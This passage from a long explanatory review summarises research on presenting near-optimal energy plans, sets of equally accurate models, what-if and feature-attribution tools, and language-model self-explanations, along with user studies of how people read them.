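2. It finds the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner region.
3. It uses the full energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point.
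4. It adds this plan to the inner region. If the point itself was not near-optimal, it also cuts the part around that point off the outer region.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two regions almost coincide.

The distance in step 2 is

d = max over z in the outer region of ( min over y in the inner region of ‖z − y‖ )

Here ‖z − y‖ is the largest difference between the two plans in any one technology. If d is 0.1 gigawatts (GW), then for every near-optimal plan, the inner region contains a plan that differs from it by at most 0.1 GW in each technology.

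Turan and colleagues tested this on a model of the Swiss energy system in 2050, looking at six kinds of power plant. Their method reached a distance of 1 GW after 30 rounds and 0.1 GW after 144. None of the five older methods they tested got below 1 GW in 200 rounds, and Hop, Skip and Jump hardly improved. Hop, Skip and Jump also missed plans that combine a lot of wind, solar and gas, so a planner using it could have wrongly concluded that a country with a lot of wind power should not build the other two.

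The comparison makes the results of some older methods look worse than they were. Methods that search in random directions found an inner region of about the same volume as ORACLE's, but they couldn't show that little lay outside it. They also missed some plans, including one with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. ORACLE's calculation in step 2 gets slower as the number of plans grows, and the method doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a particular dam, because they have no in-between options.

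A complete map also includes plans that nobody would want. In the town, 101 units of wind and 1 of solar cost 1,020.30, which is within the 3% margin, but the all-wind plan uses less of both. *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) proposes filtering out such plans and finds that older methods tend to produce fewer useful plans than a search designed to avoid the unwanted ones.

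### Charts and sliders for choosing a plan

A planner can plot near-optimal plans on an ordinary chart if there are only two technologies, but a common choice for more is parallel coordinates. Each technology or goal has a vertical axis, the axes stand side by side, and each plan is a line that crosses every axis at the plan's value for that technology or goal. Dragging the pointer along part of an axis ("brushing") highlights the plans that pass through that part. For example, a planner could highlight all plans with less than 20 units of wind and see what they cost.

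According to *Interactive Optimization With Parallel Coordinates*, these charts get cluttered when they contain many plans, and they can't show the relationship between every pair of axes. Relationships are easiest to see between neighbouring axes. In the town, the lines between the wind and solar axes would cross, because more wind means less solar. With six axes, only 5 of the 15 pairs are neighbours, so users have to drag the axes into a new order to see the rest. The paper cites a comparison by Akle and others in which people explored options more effectively with parallel coordinates than with radar charts or tables, although parallel coordinates were the least familiar of the three.

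A display that shows only the range of each choice hides more. Both wind and solar can be anywhere from 0 to 100 in the town, but someone who picks 20 of each has supplied only 40 of the 100 units. Linked sliders prevent this mistake. Whenever the user moves one slider, the software recalculates how far each of the others can go:

lowest setting of slider 1 = min x₁ such that (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is near-optimal

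with x₂ to xₙ held at their current settings. The highest setting is the corresponding maximum.

Linked sliders can also make the choice look smaller than it is. Suppose the town's sliders are at 60 units of wind and 40 of solar, with a 3% margin. The wind slider can only move between 60 and 61.8, because less wind would leave the town short and more would cost too much. The solar slider can only move between 40 and about 41.7. A user could easily conclude that the town has almost no choice, although it could switch entirely to solar by changing both amounts together.

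### The Longyearbyen study

In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) tried out linked sliders with residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard that has closed its coal power plant and now runs on diesel. The researchers calculated 56,050 workable energy systems. Five sliders set the investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. As people moved them, the display updated seven measures, including cost, emissions, land use and how vulnerable the supply would be. The software shaded unreachable settings in red and marked the cheapest plan with a line on each slider.

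The margin was 125%, so people could choose plans that cost more than twice as much as the cheapest. This gave the sliders a far wider range than they would have in the town.

Over five days in March 2024, 126 residents (about 5% of the population) designed an energy system, mostly in 5 to 20 minutes. The researchers recruited them in places such as the grocery store, the library and two cafés. Half of the plans cost at least 91% more than the cheapest plan. Most people invested heavily in solar and hydrogen storage, which the cheapest plan left out, while the typical investment in wind and green fuels was close to the cheapest plan's.

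When the researchers asked afterwards how much extra cost would be acceptable, the median answer was 15%. Nearly half of the participants said they had prioritised the price of electricity. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have expected to pay, since Norway heavily subsidises the settlement, and question how well participants understood the cost. The interface probably contributed too. Expensive plans far outnumber cheap ones in a region with five dimensions and such a wide margin, so someone who paid little attention to cost would tend to end up far from the cheapest plan. Everyone also began from the same arbitrary plan, which may have influenced where they finished.

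The study didn't test whether people understood the energy system better. The researchers report, based on written comments such as "Well done and gets you thinking", that participants felt better informed. There is some evidence that people could steer the tool. For every measure except the price of heat, those who said they had prioritised it did better on it, on average, than those who hadn't. But the display always showed every measure, so people could have managed this by trial and error. Vågerö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Swiss electricity in which an interactive tool did not necessarily give people more insight than a few fixed scenarios.

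Several participants wanted options that the sliders didn't offer, such as coal, nuclear power or using less energy. The researchers had left out coal for political reasons and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big. Even a complete map of near-optimal plans covers only the options that somebody put into the model.

### Models that are almost equally accurate

The same idea applies to systems that make predictions, with errors in place of costs. Many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it relative to a reference model f₀ that performs well enough. A model f belongs to the set if

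error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

Suppose three hospital models are each 90% accurate on the same 100 patients. If each is wrong about a different ten, the models disagree on 30 of the 100 patients, and the prediction the doctor sees for each of those 30 depends on which model the hospital happened to install. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this share, here 30%, the ambiguity of the set of models. Models can also make the same prediction for different reasons, which ambiguity doesn't capture.

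Models that perform almost equally well can disagree about a large share of people, and that share can differ between groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models that predict whether defendants will commit another violent crime. Models within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. These figures include anyone for whom even one model disagreed with the others, so they don't measure how evenly the models were split.

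Software can rarely list every model that is nearly as good as the best, except for simple kinds such as small decision trees. But a sample may be enough. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of varied models gave nearly the same estimates of disagreement as a set of about two million trees.

Several tools display these sets. *TimberTrek* (2022) summarises hundreds to tens of thousands of decision trees in one chart and lets users search for trees with the properties they want. The dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) shows the range of the models' predictions for each case, and which features matter most across the set. For a patient, it could show "between 35% and 70%" instead of "yes". *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that showing users the whole set would let them pick a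 model that fits their knowledge and constraints. Brill and colleagues wanted something similar for plans.

### How people respond to disagreement between models

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what people do when they see several equally accurate models. They trained many decision trees and kept 30 to 36 that were each right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about one topic: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then saw predictions from one, three or five trees, with the reasons for each, and could change their answer.

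On income and dating, people who saw three models were more accurate than people who saw one (73.7% against 70.6% on income, and about 68% against 64% on dating). On reoffending, they were not significantly more accurate. People who saw five models were not significantly more accurate than people who saw one on any topic.

The table shows what people did when the majority of three models disagreed with their first answer.

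| Topic | Switched to the right answer: models unanimous | Models split 2–1 | Kept their own right answer: models unanimous | Models split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting model made people much more willing to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. When people disagreed with the models, their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time if the models were split and 53% to 57% if they were unanimous, a difference that was significant only for income. Seeing the models split therefore changed how much people relied on them more than it helped people tell good advice from bad. When five models split three to two, the advice did not significantly change people's accuracy.

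The benefit of three models may also come mostly from the majority being right more often than a single model, rather than from people seeing the models disagree. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The trees learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and the gain would be smaller. No group saw only the majority's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better answer from the effect of seeing the disagreement.

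AI agents that analyse data face a similar problem, because there are often several defensible ways to analyse the same data. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people with some training in statistics what they believed about two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Participants then saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine analyses for the other. Those three or nine used different defensible methods, and their results ranged from negative to positive. Afterwards, participants stated their beliefs again.

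When people saw several analyses rather than one, they gave less weight to extreme results (the weight of advice was 0.28 lower) and ended up closer to the middle result. They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding. When they saw only one analysis, they rarely suggested specific alternatives themselves.

However, people hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect. They seem to have used the alternatives more to find a better single estimate than to judge how uncertain it was. The experiment probably overstates the usual benefit, because the single analysis always had the highest or lowest result. Showing nine analyses had only slightly more effect than showing three, and this difference was uncertain. The three always included the lowest, middle and highest results,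 so they already showed the full range.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) found that learning that models disagree about some cases did not significantly change how fair people thought a system was overall. For those cases, people preferred to let a human expert decide, and they liked random choice least.

When an expert sees only one model's score, their decision might still depend on which of several similarly accurate models produced it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the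 chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The margin of error includes an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the higher score could have raised their chances by as much as a quarter. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, while Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had only a short profile. Because each officer saw only one score per applicant, we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have decided differently if they had known the models disagreed.

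## Showing how the result changes when the inputs change

In the earlier energy example, a small rise in the cost of wind power switched the town's cheapest plan from all wind to all solar. A planner who knows this can check that cost before building anything. Similarly, a doctor who knows which readings would reverse the hospital system's answer can measure them again.

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of what-if analysis. Sensitivity analysis changes an input and calculates the effect on the output. Goal seeking looks for inputs that would produce a desired output. Importance analysis identifies the inputs with the most influence. People often use a tool made for one of these purposes to answer a question about another, which can badly mislead them.

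### Four tools

The simplest tool changes one input and keeps the others as they are. If f is the model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the entries in a patient's record, the effect of adding Δ to the first entry is

f(x₁ + Δ, x₂, …) − f(x₁, x₂, …)

Repeating this for many values of x₁ gives that patient's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The curve is exact for that patient, but another patient's may look different.

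A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves of all n patients in the data:

PD(x₁) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂, …)

To calculate partial dependence at a blood pressure of 120, the software sets every patient's blood pressure to 120, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the predictions. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes this as the most popular way to display the effect of an input.

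Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, reduce each input to two numbers. Both are shares of the variance of the output:

first-order index of xᵢ = Var( E[f | xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

total index of xᵢ = E[ Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that learning xᵢ alone would remove, on average. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, after learning every input except xᵢ. If f = 2x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are independent and equally variable, both indices are 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. If an input's total index is higher than its first-order index, its effect depends on other inputs.

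A counterfactual is the smallest change that flips the result. The software looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that the hospital system would have returned "no" if the patient had spent one less day in hospital. The answer depends on how the designer measures the distance between inputs. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that users and designers may disagree about how much effort a change takes. The answer also describes only the model, so discharging the patient a day earlier might change the prediction without making the patient any healthier.

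### Feature attributions

Feature attributions divide a single prediction among the inputs, usually as a bar for each input that points left or right. SHAP, a common method based on game theory, reveals the inputs to the model in every possible order and averages how much the expected prediction changes when each one appears. With two inputs, the contribution of the first is

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

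where v is the average prediction when only the inputs in brackets are known.

LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case in question. As Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, explain, it generates similar cases and chooses weights w for a linear model g(x) = Σ w_d x_d that keep

Σ c(x) × (f(x) − g(x))²

small, with a penalty on large weights. Cases closer to the original count for more, through the factor c(x). The contribution of input d is then w_d × x_d.

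For images, a saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. In the simplest version, that influence is how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

### An effect that averages out

Suppose a model's output is the product of two independent inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, and each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input could represent whether a patient takes a drug, and the second a gene that determines whether the drug helps or harms. The table shows what each tool returns when both inputs are +1, which makes the output +1.

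| Tool | Result for either input |
|---|---|
| Changing one input | Output falls from +1 to −1 |
| Partial dependence | Flat line at 0 |
| First-order index | 0 |
| Total index | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Changing this input alone is enough |
| SHAP | +0.5 |

The curve is flat because half of the cases have x₂ = +1 and half have x₂ = −1, so PD(x₁) = ½ × x₁ − ½ × x₁ = 0. The first-order index is 0 because someone who knows only x₁ can't tell whether the output is +1 or −1. The total index of x₁ is 1 because knowing only x₂ doesn't help either, so all of the variance remains. An analyst who looked only at the curves and the first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one always reverses the output.

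Attributions avoid this mistake, but people can misread them as showing which way to change each input. If x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, the output is −1 and SHAP gives both inputs a contribution of −0.5. Someone could raise the output by lowering x₁ or raising x₂, so two inputs with the same negative contribution can need changes in opposite directions.

Software can avoid the flat line by drawing regional curves. It looks for a condition that splits the cases into groups with similar individual curves, then draws one curve per group. Here it would draw a rising line for x₂ = +1 and a falling line for x₂ = −1. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) applies the idea to a model that predicts bike rentals. At 8 am, the time of day adds 246 to the prediction on working days and subtracts 122 on days off. A single curve would average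 these two effects into one number.

In the paper's user study, 25 people answered questions about how the time of day affects rentals. They got 54% right with regional curves and 34% right with the main alternative, an overall curve plus heatmaps for pairs of inputs. The study didn't test the overall curve alone, so it doesn't show whether regional curves are better than ordinary ones. The researchers also did not balance the order in which people used the two displays.

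An input's effect seems to be hard to read in any format when it depends on other inputs. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that displays such effects for single predictions. Everyone who tested it had a lot of experience with machine learning, and they all struggled with the part that showed how inputs interact, although three eventually felt they understood it.

### Inputs that move together

Suppose two inputs, each between 0 and 1, are always equal in the data, perhaps because a hospital enters the same measurement in two fields. Three models could learn to use them differently.

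| Model | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Smallest change that raises the output from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | Slope 1 | Flat | Raise x₁ by 0.2 |
| f = x₂ | Flat | Slope 1 | Raise x₂ by 0.2 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.5 | Raise both by 0.2 |

The models make identical predictions on every record, so testing on these data cannot distinguish them. Each chart describes its own model accurately, but the chart an analyst sees depends on which model training happened to produce. The difference matters once the inputs no longer match, for instance when a nurse corrects one field and forgets the other.

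Sobol indices have the same problem if the software varies the inputs independently. The indices of the two inputs are then 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for the third. If the software keeps the inputs equal, as they are in the data, every first-order index is 1 and every total index is 0. The indices are then the same for all three models, and the total indices make it look as if neither input matters.

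Partial dependence can also reflect cases that don't exist. Suppose a fourth model returns x₁, but adds 10 whenever the two inputs differ by more than 0.5. It makes the same predictions on the data as the others. But if the values are spread evenly, its partial dependence curve for x₁ falls from 5 at the left edge to 0.5 in the middle and rises to 6 at the right edge. The U shape comes entirely from impossible records, such as one with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9. Apley points out that flexible models can't be expected to make sensible predictions so far from their training data.

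Averaging only over real cases whose x₁ is close to the value of interest avoids the impossible records but mixes the effects of the two inputs. For the model f = x₂, the curve for x₁ would have a slope of 1, although the model does not use x₁.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. The software divides the range of x₁ into short intervals.
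2. For each case in an interval, it moves x₁ from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the other inputs as they are, and records how much the prediction changes.
3. It averages these changes within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

ALE moves each case only a short distance, so the software never has to combine x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 0.9. The ALE curve for x₁ is flat for the model f = x₂ and straight with a slope of 1 for the fourth model, which matches how both models behave near the data. But ALE gives a different result for each of the first three models, so it can't show which one to use. In the product example, the ALE curve is still flat because the changes cancel out, and regional curves are needed to show them.

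*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing a bar chart of the data under a partial dependence curve, so that doctors can see where the curve is based on few patients. Two of the experts consulted thought that users might need a good knowledge of AI to connect the two charts. The bars also don't show when combinations of values are missing. In the example above, they would show that every value of x₁ and every value of x₂ is well represented.

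### Whether explanations reveal a misleading cue

An image model can rely on a cue that has nothing to do with its task, like the chest drains in the earlier X-ray example. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal when a model does this. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some models, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

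To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. It counted as sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps from four methods highlighted the tag when a flawed model processed an image that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for matching the tag's true position, where 1 is perfect. But the maps also highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61), so someone who saw a bright tag could easily blame a sound model. The method that matched the tag best for flawed models also matched it best for sound ones. None of the four methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

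The second kind, concept activation, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. The third kind ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. More of the top-ranked images contained the cue when the model was flawed, but a user would have to choose the right test image and know what to look for.

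This assumes that someone already suspects the cue. When the researchers used only ordinary images and concepts, none of the methods reliably exposed the flaw. Three of the four saliency methods produced maps that differed substantially from a sound model's maps of the same images, but an engineer who has only the flawed model can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The researchers told some of them about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

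| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: flawed model | Told: sound model | Told: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Saliency maps and concepts made unwarned people doubt the flawed model somewhat, but not enough to reject it. Those who saw influential training images gave both models the same lukewarm rating. Even among people who had been warned, only those who saw concepts rejected the flawed model. Small differences in the table mean little, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse and the warned group without explanations rated the flawed model above the sound one.

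When someone already suspects that a model relies on a cue, the researchers' own check seems more useful than any of the explanations. Pasting a hospital tag onto 100 X-rays and counting how many predictions change is a what-if test that needs little interpretation. A search, such as one for weak slices, has to find the cue first if nobody suspects it.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

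A newer study suggests that people seldom notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer to their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed 316 people how a model scored applicants for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw either SHAP bars or ICE curves and answered ten questions. The chart contained the answers to four of them, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

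With only a chart and a short note about it, people who saw SHAP bars answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly. But they recognised only 29% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, and people who saw ICE curves recognised 16%. A typical unanswerable question for SHAP was whether the score would rise if one of the applicant's values increased. As the product example shows, the bars don't contain this information.

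Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine other people and found out how such mistakes arise. One person reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and should go up. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. Everyone ranked features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves, which show how the score would change if a value changed, not how much the current value contributed. Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. People tended to pick a favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them.

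The researchers therefore built a chatbot that told people when their question went beyond the chart, explained why, and then showed an explanation that did answer it. People practised with the chatbot and took the test without it. They recognised 66% of the unanswerable questions with SHAP and 61% with ICE. People who practised with a version that gave the warning but no second explanation recognised 50% and 34%. Those who used the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But they spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice.

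### Seeing how the model works

If a model is simple enough, a designer can show its formula instead of an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and both versions predicted the same price for nearly all of the apartments. Some people saw the model's formula, which in the two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions.

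The first experiment tested simulatability by first asking people to guess what the model would predict. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the most accurate, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the least accurate. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Both groups would have done better by copying the model.

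The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added value for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Although seeing the formula helped people predict the model's output, those who saw it corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

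The numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who had just predicted the model's high price may have become anchored to it. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth, people were not asked to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula still corrected the mistake less. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected it about as well as people who had not seen the formula.

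This supports the idea that people overlooked the layout. But the message was unusually helpful because the researchers knew where the model would fail and named the relevant features. Software that flags unusual cases would not always pick the right ones. Asking people for their own estimate first doesn't need such software. However, the third experiment differed from the others in several ways, so it isn't certain that this step made the difference.

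### Counterfactuals and what-if displays

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described a house that the AI would value at €50,000 less, with a living area of, say, 100 square metres in the exact version or 95 to 105 in the version with ranges.

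Over the first 20 houses, people who saw ranges were the only group to estimate prices significantly better than people without an explanation. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and exact counterfactuals came close to beating no explanation (p = 0.079), so this result doesn't establish the superiority of ranges that the researchers claim. They also treat these estimates as a measure of understanding, but people could have improved just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, which was on the screen.

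The next 20 houses were a better test, because people had to predict the AI's price without seeing it. None of the explanations helped. This fits the apartment experiments, where people predicted a model's output well after seeing a formula with two numbers. When a model has ten inputs, each counterfactual describes one small part of its behaviour, and people may not be able to combine twenty of them into a general picture.

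In the last part, people chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so choosing it was generally sensible. The researchers did not vary its accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would have known when to reject it.

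In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from estate agents. Their display starts with a similar house whose price is known and changes it step by step, ideally one attribute at a time, until it matches the house being valued. After each step, the display shows how the AI's estimate has changed. The researchers report that users were more accurate with this display than with similar houses alone or with adjustments based on a straight-line formula. The steps follow the AI's actual behaviour, so they can show, for example, that extra floor area adds less value to a house that is already large.

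More detail doesn't always lead to better decisions. Wang and colleagues added the uncertainty of each input, such as an unreliable sensor reading, to the bars of a LIME chart. People understood the system better but took longer, and their decisions did not improve. Shrinking the bars of unreliable inputs and giving more weight to the others did improve decisions.

Many evaluations of counterfactuals only collect people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants rated 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and understandability, but did not have to predict anything. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports that 20 people found it useful to edit a photograph of a bird and see when a classifier changed its answer. One participant thought this would help them work out rules for how the input affects the output.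 A researcher could test such rules by asking the person to predict the classifier's answer for the next bird.

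## Explaining and summarising AI behaviour in words

Charts of inputs and outputs take practice to read. A language model can instead describe an AI system's behaviour in sentences that almost anyone can read, though they may not be true. The table shows the main kinds of text and how each can go wrong.

| Text | How software produces it | It is false if | It is incomplete if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one answer | The model that gave the answer also writes reasons for it | The reasons played no part in the answer | Something else influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question |
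| Summary of many outputs | A language model reads a collection of answers and describes what they have in common | The pattern is absent, or rarer than the wording suggests | It leaves out other patterns or important exceptions |
| Translation of internal activity | A trained network turns the model's activations on one token into sentences | The activations don't carry the information described | The information is in another layer or on another token |

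### Explanations a model writes about its own answers

A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or justify the answer afterwards. Only the chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model processes it first. Either explanation can differ from the calculation that produced the answer, and researchers have found cases where this happens.

An inaccurate explanation might still help people predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version and rated their confidence. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

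With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added | Is this animal, a large wild tiger, a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
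| Quantity changed | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption changed | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so even the largest gain from the explanation is only six more correct predictions, too few to rank the types of change. The types differ much more in difficulty. When the new question changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, with or without the explanation.

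Participants' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Sometimes the explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

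No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions, but this is truer of the language models they tested as judges than of people. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of that gain may come from attempting more questions. They matched the participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for people.

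Explanations don't always make people more confident. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found almost the same confidence in decisions whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or explained nothing (5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7).

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Someone who uses an AI's answer usually needs to know whether it is right, not just to predict it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern. People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw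 the explanation.

The researchers then compared explanations with probabilities for each possible answer, using separate groups of 20 people. They chose questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly. One experiment used the same kind of visual puzzle, and the other used written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Kept the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
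|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people who saw explanations. But the differences among the displays were not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two groups may have had different mistakes to catch.

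On the logic questions, the AI's explanations worked best by a wide margin, and the people who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI alone. This may be because readers can check a written argument against a written question line by line, while a description of shapes is harder to compare with a picture. Even with the explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper reports identical test statistics for corrected mistakes and overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

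Other experiments give less reason for optimism. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations led people to follow more of the right advice but didn't make them better at spotting wrong advice. With explanations, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is not a significant difference.

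The content of an explanation probably matters, and specific evidence gives people something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that people playing a question-answering game switched answers appropriately 12% more often when an explanation cited specific evidence from the question.

### Transcripts and marked errors in speech translation

Designers can also show people an intermediate product of the system, or mark where the system has probably gone wrong. Han, Balepur and colleagues compared the two in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a game with 45 people. Each of the 16 rounds had a passage of spoken French, a machine translation into English and a reading question. A separate program answered the question from the translation. Participants decided which sentences to send to a professional translator first.

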